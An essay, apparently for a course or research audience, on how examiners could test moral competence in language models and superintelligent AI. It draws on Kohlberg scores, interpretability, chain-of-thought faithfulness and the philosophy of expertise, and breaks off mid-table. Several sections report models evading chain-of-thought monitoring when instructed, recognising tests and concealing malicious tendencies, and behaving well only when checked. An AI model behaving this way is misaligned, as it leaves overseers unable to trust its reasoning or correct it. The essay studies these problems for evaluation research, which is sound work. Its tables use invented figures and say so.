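Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including Heinz, and had an AI judge sort more than 600 responses into Kohlberg's stages. The judge placed 86% of them at stage 5 or 6, compared with about 20% for people. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, had an average stage of 5.17. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", in which models acquire the language of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it.

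When a small model's answers score at a higher Kohlberg stage than those of nearly every human adult, the score is probably a poor measure of the model's competence. The researchers' other arguments are less convincing. Each model scored at nearly the same stage on every dilemma, which they take as a sign that it wasn't reasoning about the dilemmas. But a committed Kantian would also give principled reasons every time. They also report that some models gave high-stage justifications for choices they associate with lower-stage reasoning. In Kohlberg's scheme, though, people at the same stage can defend opposite decisions, so it is unclear how a choice alone can indicate a stage.

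A superintelligent system's justifications could be even weaker evidence of its real reasons. A person who has decided for a bad reason often struggles to find a good one, and an interviewer who keeps asking may notice. A superintelligent system could presumably write an excellent defence of any verdict, tailored to its evaluators.

### The facsimile problem

In February 2026, the philosopher Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in Nature for testing moral competence in language models. They call the main difficulty the *facsimile problem*. As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) summarises it, the way these models are built does not guarantee that the process producing a moral answer resembles the reasoning given in it. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* compares this to a student who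 copies the right answer from a neighbour.

Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests, which use cases that an imitator would probably get wrong, and confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence. Familiar dilemmas don't suit adversarial tests because models' training data probably includes them, along with the commentary. In one of the roadmap's examples, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son can have a child, who would biologically be the son's half-sibling. The usual objections to incest mostly don't apply here, even though the case sounds like incest. A model that raises those objections anyway may be reacting to words it associates with a taboo.

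The roadmap's second challenge is *moral multidimensionality*. Many considerations can bear on a case, and which ones matter depends on the context. The UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, gives the example of lying to a spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday never matters. Haas and colleagues therefore want test questions with many features examiners can change, some morally relevant and some not. Examiners should also vary the format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

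They also raise the problem of *pluralism*. Moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life, and no test can remove that variation. They suggest that developing evaluations for particular cultures may require an international effort. Such evaluations are sensible for a system that gives everyday advice, but for a superintelligent system they could build existing moral mistakes into the scoring key.

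May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, but thinks future ones might.

### Changing one feature at a time

*Moral evaluations*, Moore and Gottlieb's material for a class at Stanford, gives two versions of the sperm-donation case. In one, the father donates through a licensed clinic with everyone's consent. In the other, he insists on having sex with his son's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. Nearly everyone would judge these differently, but they differ in several ways at once, so a model could tell them apart by noticing the sex, the secrecy or the missing clinic.

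A more precise test would keep the clinic in every version and change only whether the husband agrees or is deceived. Separately, it would add a sentence saying that the clinic shares a building with a support group for victims of incest. The sentence has no bearing on whether the donation is right, but it puts a taboo word into the story. Suppose examiners collect 400 answers to each of the four versions, and the model calls the donation acceptable this often:

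| | Husband agrees | Husband is deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Support group not mentioned | 90% | 20% |
| Support group mentioned | 60% | 10% |

Deception lowers approval by 70 points in the first row and 50 in the second, an average of 60. Mentioning the support group lowers it by 30 points when the husband agrees and 10 when he is deceived, an average of 20. Each average has a standard error of at most 2.5 points, so neither effect is likely to be due to chance. A competent test-taker's approval should fall sharply with deception and hardly change when the support group is mentioned. This invented model's approval does fall sharply with deception, but mentioning the support group, which is irrelevant, has a third as large an effect.

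A model that approved of the donation 90% of the time in all four versions would pass the check on the irrelevant sentence, even though deception made no difference to its answers. Examiners therefore need to change relevant features as well as irrelevant ones, whereas the hospital committee only swapped names.

Examiners would need many such stories. If an irrelevant detail raised approval in half of them and lowered it in the other half, its average effect could be zero. Examiners should therefore also measure the size of each effect, regardless of direction. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite a study in which irrelevant emotional context shifted existing models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

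*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes a similar calculation for a model trained on moral choices between groups of characters. Across 20,000 artificial scenarios, the researchers estimated how much each character's presence changed the model's preference, controlling for group size. The effects of a pregnant person and a criminal differed by 22 percentage points. This measures what influenced the model, but people still have to decide whether a criminal record should count before they can mark the result. A superior reasoner might also see that a feature they had classed as irrelevant matters.

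The same test can expose an incomplete explanation. If the model said in every version that only the husband's consent mattered, the 30-point drop would show that it had left something out. But its explanations might also omit factors that the examiners had not thought to test.

### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers can test whether an answer depends on this text by removing or altering part of it and letting the model continue.

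In the earlier example, a system gives the last dose of a drug to Anna because it would raise her chance of survival by 50 points and David's by only 30. An examiner could change the 50 to 10 in the system's written reasoning. If the system then chooses David, the figure in the text probably affects its choice. If it still chooses Anna without mentioning the figure, the comparison may not have affected its choice. The system might also correct the 10 to match the medical records, in which case the examiner learns little about what produced the original answer.

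A cruder method is to delete the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, researchers often conclude that the model wrote the reasoning to justify an answer it had already reached. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stayed the same mostly on questions where the model already had a strong belief, but unfaithful reasoning was more common where its belief was weak. Similarly, an experienced doctor might name the right drug immediately and still give her true reason afterwards.

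Examiners can also add something to the question that influences the answer, then check whether the model mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models' explanations could leave out the features that had driven their predictions. According to Kasat and colleagues, later work found that two more advanced models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, also routinely wrote reasoning that did not reflect how they reached their answers. Both models are now old, but it isn't clear that newer ones avoid the problem.

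Even incomplete written reasoning can help people catch bad behaviour. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning and other output. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The accompanying technical report calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

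OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which staff told Astra to evade monitoring. Astra sometimes succeeded, which shows what it can do when asked. OpenAI also reports finding no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and says Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Still, innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence when a model can choose what its reasoning reveals. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

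Future models may do less of their reasoning in words. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a "looped" design, in which a model passes information through some of its layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not read the models' reasoning steps at all. If that happened, examiners would learn little by altering the text, because most of the reasoning would happen outside it.

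### Does the system know that this is a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a system might respond to the right considerations in a test and to different ones in ordinary use. Hartshorne and May's 1920s study of cheating depended on participants not knowing that someone was recording whether they cheated, whereas most test-takers would recognize the Heinz dilemma as a test rather than a real request.

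The simplest measure of test awareness is how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. These figures probably underestimate actual awareness, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. If a later model had a lower rate, it might recognise fewer tests or just mention them less often.

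Suppose, using invented figures, that a system acts well 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 80% of the time when it doesn't. A score based only on tests it recognises would overstate how often it acts well the rest of the time by 19 percentage points.

| Share of tests recognised | Measured good conduct | Good conduct in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80.4% | 80% |
| 20.6% | 83.9% | 80% |
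| 90% | 97.1% | 80% |

At the rates in the September 2025 report, the distortion would be small. But examiners comparing the top and bottom rows would see a large improvement even though nothing outside the tests had changed. A superintelligent system might recognise nearly every test humans could design.

Researchers can now look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), describes a tool that translates a model's internal states into words. During safety tests, the tool sometimes produced words such as "fake" and "fictional" that did not appear in the model's output. When the researchers suppressed the corresponding internal representations, the model could show malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. So at least some of the model's good behaviour seems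 to have been partly due to its recognising the test.

### What researchers can see inside a model

*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside an AI system when it produces an answer. Researchers can search a model's internal activity for information about, say, harm or fairness, but finding it there doesn't show that the model used it, as *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) warns. Similarly, a hospital's files may contain every patient's religion without anyone consulting it when allocating kidneys.

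To test whether a model uses part of its internal activity to reach an answer, researchers suppress that activity, add to it, or copy it from one prompt into another, then see whether the answer changes. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to moral concepts by adding an internal pattern associated with a concept while the model processes text.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked whether the parts of a model that change its moral verdicts are specific to morality. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by one or a few words, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. They also wrote comparison pairs about other standards, including manners and prudence. Five people rated the pairs without knowing what the researchers expected, and 227 pairs passed. The researchers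 then studied *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, in 14 fairly small open models.

In every model, the heads that changed moral verdicts were about as important for the other kinds of verdict. Disabling ten of them shrank the difference between the model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable behaviour on an existing ethics benchmark by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten heads chosen at random. These models therefore seem to judge a theft and a rude remark with much the same mechanisms. That need not be a defect, since psychologists disagree about whether people do the same.

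The study's other main result concerns internal *features*, patterns of activity that had seemed to distinguish moral from neutral prompts. Liga and colleagues found that most of them responded mainly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt. An examiner who saw one of these features become active might therefore mistake a response to a single word for evidence that the model was weighing moral considerations.

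The models represented which standard was at stake. When asked which standard a phrase involved, they favoured the same one as the human raters 81% to 92% of the time. Removing this information weakened the moral verdicts of seven of the eight models tested by 2% to 11%, so it had only a small influence on them.

Gurnee and colleagues provide evidence linking a model's internal ethical concepts to its behaviour. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how strongly each internal state disposes a model to say a given word later, averaged over a thousand texts. In one experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model also behaved better when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained it directly to do so. After this training, the lens detected words such as "honest" and "integrity" in the model's internal states while it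 worked. Suppressing these representations largely undid the improvement.

This is much better evidence than an eloquent explanation, because removing the ethical concepts changed what the model did. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had put the concepts there themselves, and an examiner of an unfamiliar system would not have that advantage. Gurnee and colleagues also say that the lens captures only part of what it is meant to capture. In its basic form, it can find only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. If a superintelligent system used a moral concept that no human had, the vocabulary would have no word for it.

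### Would internal evidence make understanding unnecessary?

Examiners might not need to follow the argument for a verdict if they could see what produced it. If they could establish that the kidney system really weighed years of life and ignored postcodes, for example, its explanation would matter much less.

Internal evidence would be very useful, but it can show only which considerations influenced an answer. Moral competence also requires that those considerations make the answer appropriate. A complete map of the kidney system might prove that years of life determined the result, but the 70-year-old could still object that every patient has an equal claim to treatment. No measurement of the system would answer that ethical objection.

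Internal evidence is more useful for finding faults. If suppressing the representation of a patient's race changed who got the kidney, the committee would have good grounds to reject the decision without following the rest of the argument. Even then, it would need to know what role the representation played. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "manipulation" in a model's internal states, but a system might represent manipulation because it was planning to manipulate someone or because it was trying to avoid doing so. Similarly, a system might represent race to correct for a medical test that is less accurate for some groups.

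If an argument is merely too long, judges could use internal evidence to identify which of the 10,000 steps affected the verdict, but they would still have to assess those steps. If the argument depends on a concept that humans lack, researchers might find an internal pattern that humans have no name for, strengthen it, and record which patients then got kidneys. They could learn to predict the system's decisions this way without learning why the pattern should matter.

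### Would people pass the same tests?

A student in Moore and Gottlieb's class asked whether we could prove humans competent by the standard that Haas and colleagues set for language models. The question is fair, because people's moral judgments shift with the order of the cases, and many people condemn harmless acts that break a taboo, such as the one in the title of *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* Psychologists call it *moral dumbfounding* when people maintain such a judgment but cannot give a reason for it. Some people would surely react the same way to the sperm-donation case.

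Zhu and Lazar argue that unequal comparisons have made models look worse than they are. In an earlier benchmark, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and models lost marks when their free-form answers missed some. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write such lists themselves. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, whereas the models' free-form answers had scored 68% to 72%. The models also raised many considerations that the philosophers had left out.

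These results weaken the claim that models don't know which considerations matter. They don't show much about competence, because the test barely separated strong models from weak ones. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a list mainly demonstrates knowledge, and that organising the points into a reasonable answer is a different task. They also leave aside how performance relates to competence. A model could list every relevant consideration and then decide on some other basis.

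The student's question is a good reason not to demand perfection. Examiners could also give the four versions of the sperm-donation case to people, and compare how much the irrelevant sentence shifts their answers and the model's. If it shifted people's answers by 25 points and a model's by 20, it would be odd to deny competence only to the model. But people's failures would not make the model's explanations any more faithful. We also have other reasons to trust people. Their mistakes are mostly familiar, colleagues can often spot them, and a biased doctor treats a limited number of patients, while a single model could make the same mistake in every hospital that used it.

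The philosopher Matthew Brophy would stop looking for the real reasons. *Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) argues that language models are too opaque for anyone to find coherent reasons inside them, and that demanding full transparency treats them as if they had human minds. Brophy would instead judge a system by whether it reliably behaves as a human moral agent would, accepts correction, and gives justifications that the public can assess, even if those justifications don't describe what caused the decision.

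Later interpretability results suggest that Brophy was too pessimistic about looking inside AI systems, although they are still far from fully explaining any moral decision. His standard is reasonable for a system like the self-driving bus in his example, because people can see whether it brakes for pedestrians. Haas and colleagues reply, as quoted in the UAB Reporter, that competence is probably the best evidence that a system will keep performing well at scale. A bus that brakes for the right reasons is more likely to brake in a situation that nobody tested. Brophy's standard also gives little guidance for a system whose ethics might be better than ours, because the goal is no longer to behave as a human would, and people may not be able to tell from its decisions whether it has behaved well.

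## Can a record on checkable questions justify trust on uncheckable ones?

People often have to rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient whose two surgeons disagree, for example, has to decide which one to believe without medical training. *Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), examines how someone in that position can reasonably trust one expert more than the other. It considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Even the best moral philosophers might be in the patient's position when they judge a superintelligent system's moral reasoning.

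### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion, but she may notice that one expert has an answer to every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first expert knows more. He puts less trust in quick, polished answers, because a witness can be coached to give them. A superintelligent system would presumably have an impressive answer to every objection even when it was wrong, so its answers would be weak evidence of knowledge unless the objections came from an equally capable rival.

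Agreement among experts can be misleading too. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement is no further evidence that he is right. Agreement among a thousand copies of an AI system would likewise add no evidence beyond the opinion of one copy.

Suppose a committee thinks a new kidney rule is as likely to be fair as unfair. System X, which is right about such questions 80% of the time, says that the rule is fair. The odds that it is fair are now 4 to 1. If system Y agrees, the committee should multiply those odds by

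P(Y agrees | X is right) / P(Y agrees | X is wrong)

The figures below are invented.

| System Y | Agrees when X is right | Agrees when X is wrong | Chance that the rule is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of X | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| A model with similar training | 95% | 85% | 82% |
| An independent system that is also right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 94% |

Y's agreement with X is evidence that X is right only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y might reach its view by a separate route, or it might look hard for flaws in X's argument and find none. Systems from different companies are better for this than copies of one system, but they learn from much of the same human writing and could pick up the same moral blind spots from it.

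Patients also trust surgeons because other surgeons have examined and licensed them. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), describes an "escalating ladder" that would extend this kind of vetting to AI. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, whether or not they liked the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to build better systems, which would then grade the next generation, and the process would repeat. This works only if each generation can recognise philosophy somewhat better than its own. People often can, but later generations of AI might not, and no human would notice. Bentham's Bulldog also accepts that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case the ladder could lead to several different moralities.

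Interests and biases are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Examiners should likewise be suspicious of a system's moral advice when its developer stands to gain from it. They could ask several companies' systems the same question and see whether each system's answer favours its own developer. But the comparison wouldn't reveal a bias that all the systems shared, such as one towards giving AI systems more power.

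Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. He argues that a layperson can sometimes check one, even though she doesn't know the answers at first, because some answers are out of her reach only for a time. Most people today can't tell whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether one happens. Luck is also unlikely to explain a good record when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor repeatedly picks a medicine that works from the thousands available.

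A superintelligent system could build an excellent record of this kind in medicine or engineering. With the kidney rule, people could eventually count how many patients had survived, but they could never look up whether the rule had been fair.

### McGrath's missing independent check

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that moral experts are hard to identify because we can't check their answers the way we check forecasts. In *Sarah McGrath*, an interview by Pierson and Gibert, she gives the example of two weather apps that disagree about whether it will rain in the next half hour. We can go outside and see which is right, without knowing any meteorology. But if Peter Singer, a utilitarian, disagrees with Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, we can only use our own moral judgment to decide between them. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) quotes a 2008 paper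 in which McGrath says that we lack an "independent check" on who is getting moral questions right, or at least one that isn't itself controversial.

This makes choosing a moral adviser circular. Someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find out who gives good directions, but Pierson and Gibert point out that someone with terrible moral judgment will tend to pick advisers who share it. The people who most need a moral expert are therefore the least able to find one.

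Qualifications don't solve the problem. Singer proposes that moral experts are people who reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, are well informed about the facts and have time to think. McGrath replies that undergraduates who pay attention in an introductory course meet this standard, and that philosophy professors, who meet it easily, still disagree about all kinds of moral questions. It is even disputed whether studying arguments is good moral training, and McGrath suggests that being brought up by virtuous people might be just as good.

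McGrath's 2011 paper, *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, starts from the view that there are moral facts and presents a puzzle for that view, not a refutation of it. If there are moral facts, some people should be better than others at finding them, and it should make sense to take their word. Yet it sounds odd to say "I think eating meat is fine, but my wife says it's wrong, so I believe it's wrong."

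*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the oddness of moral deference by comparing it with deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than we are. If that is right, deferring to an AI system would stop being odd once we had good evidence that it was better placed. McGrath's problem is how to get that evidence.

### Can we do without an independent check?

Sliwa, another philosopher, thinks McGrath's demand is too strong, because we have no independent check on our own moral judgment either. If assessing anyone's moral reliability required such a check, we couldn't assess our own. This is a good reply to someone who doubts that moral reliability can ever be assessed, but it doesn't help examiners choose between two systems that disagree.

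McGrath herself describes one kind of evidence that might justify such trust. If you and I have often disagreed about moral questions, and I have usually come to accept your view after further thought, then I have some reason to think you are more likely to be right about our current disagreements. Examiners could keep a similar record for an AI system by writing down their own verdicts before hearing the system's, then checking a year later which verdicts they accept.

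The delay matters because the effects of persuasion can fade substantially within months, as Hackenburg and colleagues found. Examiners should also have the system argue for some answers it considers wrong. If they were persuaded of those answers as often as the ones it considers right, their changes of mind would be evidence only of its persuasiveness.

Examiners can also use moral questions that everyone agrees on. A system that saw nothing wrong with torturing people for fun would be untrustworthy on harder questions too. But nearly every candidate would pass such a test, so passing would give examiners little reason to trust one candidate over another.

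Sherman looks for signs of error rather than expertise. People are more likely to be wrong if they rely on false factual beliefs or fallacies, have money at stake, refuse to consider that they might be mistaken, or cling to whatever is already established. McGrath partly agrees with Sherman, accepting that abolitionists had good reason to think that financial interests had distorted their opponents' moral judgment. We can reach this conclusion without a list of moral truths, because we know from other subjects that money distorts judgment.

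Examiners could check an AI system for the same faults. They could compare its survival predictions with what happened to patients, correct one of its facts to see whether its verdict changed appropriately, and give it good objections to see whether it took them seriously. If it passed, it would have many of the skills that good moral reasoning needs, and examiners would have several fewer reasons to distrust it. But two systems could pass all these checks and still disagree about whether a year of life counts equally no matter whose it is.

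The results of following moral advice provide some feedback too. McGrath mentions the common view that societies with immoral policies fare worse, which would make unrest evidence of injustice. This evidence is weak, because an unjust society can stay quiet for a long time if its victims are too frightened to protest, and a just reform can cause riots.

### From forecasting to philosophy

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, proposes a more ambitious plan, which Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories even when they clash with intuition. Examiners would compare the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting,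 then put philosophical questions to the most accurate ones and trust their answers.

Human evolution gives some support to the idea that a record on checkable questions can justify trust on uncheckable ones. Evolution favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced, whether or not they could do philosophy, but it still gave us a general ability to reason. We use that ability to reach conclusions we can't check, such as that stars go on existing after they have moved too far away for us ever to see them.

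Bentham's Bulldog gives a "maybe 60%" chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. This isn't the chance that Shulman's plan would work, and it isn't tied to a date. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that AI systems that fell short would probably still be closer to the right answers than humans are.

As Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges, good reasoning about checkable questions may differ from good reasoning about uncheckable ones. Physicists have learned to give up intuitions, such as the feeling that heavy objects must fall faster than light ones, when a simple theory fits the measurements better. A system that learned to do this well might also dismiss our horror at the repugnant conclusion and accept totalism because it is simple. But in ethics there are no measurements to check the intuition against, and the intuition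 may be the best evidence we have.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that a superintelligent system might have better intuitions than ours to begin with. People often neglect the scale of a moral problem because they can't picture it, and a superintelligent system might not have this weakness. Bentham's Bulldog adds that if Shulman's plan can't make AI systems good at philosophy, it is hard to see what could assure us that they had found the right answers. That may be true, but it only shows that we might have no better option than Shulman's plan, and we could still decide not to trust the answers it produces.

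A good record should reassure us less if many ethically unreliable systems would have one too. Suppose examiners initially give a system a 50% chance of being reliable about ethics. They expect 90% of ethically reliable systems to have an excellent record in science, compared with 45% of unreliable ones. An excellent record should then raise their confidence to 67%. If every system advanced enough to be worth asking has an excellent record, the record shouldn't raise their confidence at all.

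A system might also reason carefully and honestly only when it expects people to check, perhaps because it has learned that mistakes on other questions have no consequences. Examiners could test for this with questions that only look uncheckable, such as one about the results of an unpublished medical trial. If the system did worse on these than on equally hard questions that were obviously checkable, its ordinary record would be a poor guide to its ethics.

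It would also help to know why a system had a good record. *Evaluating expertise*, a forum post, recommends looking at why an expert is accurate as well as how often, because the reason helps us estimate how far the expertise extends. If a system predicts survival rates by recalling thousands of similar patients, its success is weak evidence of its sense of fairness. But if researchers found that a system used the same internal process to look for counterexamples in mathematics and ethics, and that suppressing this process made its reasoning worse in both, a good record in mathematics would be better evidence about its ethics.

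### Philosophy that only looks good

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on decision theory, worries that a language model might learn how to do good philosophy from human writing, then lose the ability when developers train it further to produce arguments that look good to users. Even if the ability survived, people might not know how to bring it out, because they often can't recognise good philosophy.

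Dai's example is Newcomb's problem, which he thinks many professional philosophers get wrong. A nearly infallible predictor has put £1 million in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take an open box containing £1,000. Many philosophers would take both, because the money is already in the closed box or it isn't. They could say that Dai is the one who can't recognise a good argument. Even a real experiment wouldn't settle the matter. People who took one box would usually leave richer, but their opponents would reply that the predictor was rewarding irrational people.

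Shulman's plan partly avoids Dai's worry, because examiners would choose systems for being right rather than for impressing people. But developers might then train the chosen systems to explain their philosophical answers. If human raters rewarded the explanations they liked, the pressure to please them would return.

AI advice about economic policy, like AI advice about philosophy, could look good and be bad, but Dai thinks the world can probably recover from bad economic policies. He is more afraid that new technology will let people permanently lock in their current values before they have had time to improve them. He also fears that people will discover AI's weakness in philosophy only after they have built the systems, when investors have too much money at stake to wait.

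### Testing a system on past moral change

People have changed their minds about some moral questions so completely that later opinion might serve as an answer key. Examiners could train a model only on texts from before 1700, then ask it whether people may own slaves and whether women should have the same legal rights as men. If it answered that slavery and unequal rights were wrong, though nearly all of its texts accepted them, it would have avoided repeating its sources' moral mistakes. We would want a system trained on our own writing to avoid repeating ours. ProgressGym, a project from 2024, used language models trained on texts from past centuries to study moral progress.

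McGrath discusses a human version of this test. Two utilitarians were ahead of their time, Jeremy Bentham about animals and John Stuart Mill about women. Pierson and Gibert ask whether such a record should make us trust utilitarians on current disputes, such as how much future people matter. McGrath says the record counts in the utilitarians' favour, but we would also have to compare it with the records of Kantians and virtue ethicists.

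These successes may be weaker evidence than their number suggests, because slavery, women's rights and gay rights are all cases in which people extended moral concern to a group they had neglected. A model with a fixed habit of extending concern would get all three right, but it might also extend concern to things that don't warrant it, such as thermostats.

A model that condemned every established practice would also be right about slavery. Examiners therefore need to include practices that some people challenged at the time but that we still accept. Sherman points out that history is full of "moral fads", ideas that caught on for a generation or so and then faded. The three models below are invented.

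| Model | Condemns, out of 20 practices that we now condemn | Condemns, out of 20 practices that we still accept |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel | 20 | 20 |
| Conformist | 2 | 1 |
| Discerning | 14 | 3 |

The rebel model scores highest on the practices we now condemn, but only the discerning model distinguishes them from those we still accept.

Examiners would have to keep later opinion out of the training data. A modern edition of an old book may have an introduction that criticises the author's views, and a modern model given extra training on old texts may still retain information about how the argument over slavery ended. Even a collection free of later material would include a few writers who dissented from the views of their time. If the model agreed with them, examiners would need to find out whether it had recognised a good argument or was repeating text from its training data.

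A superintelligent system that had learned from modern texts couldn't take this test, because it would already know what people came to believe. Examiners could only test a different model built by the same method. That model would probably be much weaker, since far less writing survives from before 1700, and its result might not carry over to the more capable system.

The test also assumes that the later view is the better one. For slavery, we have reasons to believe this besides the abolitionists' victory. Many of slavery's defenders held false beliefs about race, and some made money from slavery. Other changes in moral opinion were for the worse. In 1927, the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that allowed the state to sterilise people whom officials considered unfit to have children. Examiners who shared the court's view could have treated the spread of such laws as moral progress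 and failed a model that objected. Today's answer key may contain similar mistakes, and a better reasoner would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

Examiners could reduce this risk by using only changes that came with better factual knowledge, survived generations of criticism and no longer depend on anyone's financial interests. But that would leave fewer cases to test, and according to some metaethical theories even these changes needn't bring people closer to a moral truth.

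### From easy moral cases to harder ones

Examiners could also test the system on present-day cases of varying difficulty and see whether success on easy cases predicts success on hard ones that experts can still judge. If it does, they have some reason to expect the system to do well on cases slightly too hard for experts to judge.

Examiners might measure difficulty by how long a panel of experts needs to reach agreement. In an invented example, a system gives the panel's answer in 98% of cases that take the panel a minute, 95% of those that take an hour and 92% of those that take a week. Before looking at the cases that take a year, examiners might predict a score of about 89%. A score of 88% would then support the trend. A score of 60% would show that the easier cases were a poor guide to the harder ones, and nobody should then rely on the trend for questions that the panel can't answer.

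Developers can test a training method in the same way. They would train a system only on the answers to the easy cases, as they would have to if people couldn't answer the hard ones, then use the panel's answers to the hard cases to grade the system.

Existing results give some reason for caution. The models that Kilov and colleagues tested did well on tidy cases, but half of them did worse than the public on messier ones. Their results on the tidy cases did not predict this drop, although difficulty may not explain all of it. Similarly, models' stock-market forecasts could be coherent on simple questions but incoherent on complex ones.

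The hard cases must also be ones on which experts eventually agree, and this may select the wrong kind of difficulty. A panel might need a week to sort out the complicated medical facts of a case, then agree at once. The same panel might never agree on whether to help one person a great deal or many people slightly. A test made up of medically complicated cases would show that a system could handle facts and long arguments, but not that it could weigh competing values.

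A trend is also a better guide just beyond the tested cases than far beyond them. A child who adds two-digit numbers correctly will probably manage three-digit ones, but we can't infer that she will be good at calculus. A system that relied on a moral concept humans lack might be doing something that none of the human-judged cases had tested. Examiners would have more reason to trust its answers to questions that are only slightly too hard for today's experts. If experts later answered such a question without the system's help, they could compare their answer with the system's earlier one, and the question would have become checkable, like Goldman's eclipse.

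## What would an adapted assessment look like, and what could it license?

Lind's Moral Competence Test may be the easiest human test to adapt for a superintelligent AI, because examiners can score how fairly the AI rates arguments on both sides of a decision without knowing which decision is right. The version below is an illustration that nobody has built or validated, and all its results are invented.

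### Rebuilding the Moral Competence Test

Lind (2017) notes in *From Donders' Dilemma to Objective Internal Assessment* that the test can separate as many influences on a rating, such as an argument's quality and the rater's own opinion, as the designer's ingenuity and the participants' patience allow. Patience isn't a limit for an AI system, so examiners could also vary an argument's length, its supposed author, and whether its conclusion would benefit the system's developer.

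| Step | Assumption removed | Assumption added | Result that would count against the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rating of arguments on both sides, but compare pairs that differ by one flaw | The two sides have equally good arguments | Nothing else that matters differs within a pair | It marks down flaws mainly in arguments against its own view |
| Write fresh dilemmas | The system hasn't seen the dilemmas or discussions of them | The new dilemmas are as demanding as the old ones | It does much worse on fresh dilemmas than on published ones |
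| Replace Kohlberg's ranking with planted flaws | People can rank moral reasoning correctly, including reasoning better than their own | Finding provable flaws goes with wider moral competence | It misses flaws that human experts find |
| Compare the ratings with conduct in realistic tasks | The system acts on the standards it applies in a test | The system treats the tasks as real | It relies on arguments at work that it would mark down in the test |

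In one new dilemma, a charity can pay either for cataract operations that would restore the sight of 3,000 elderly people this year or for a vaccination programme that would prevent 12 child deaths over the next ten years. The system chooses one, then rates arguments on both sides. One argument for vaccination counts four of the children twice, once under measles and once under deaths before the age of five. A matched version of the argument counts them once. An argument for the operations uses "need" to mean urgency in one step and the size of the benefit in another. Examiners can prove this is a flaw by using a different word for each meaning and showing that the conclusion no longer follows.

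The examiners don't have to prove that the version without the added flaw is sound. A superior system might find mistakes in it that no human has noticed and rate it low, but it should rate the version with the added flaw lower still, unless both deserve the bottom mark. The system may also be right that one side has better arguments overall. The C-score would penalise it for that judgement, so the examiners instead compare how many points it deducts for a flaw on each side.

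| Average rating, from −4 to +4 | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
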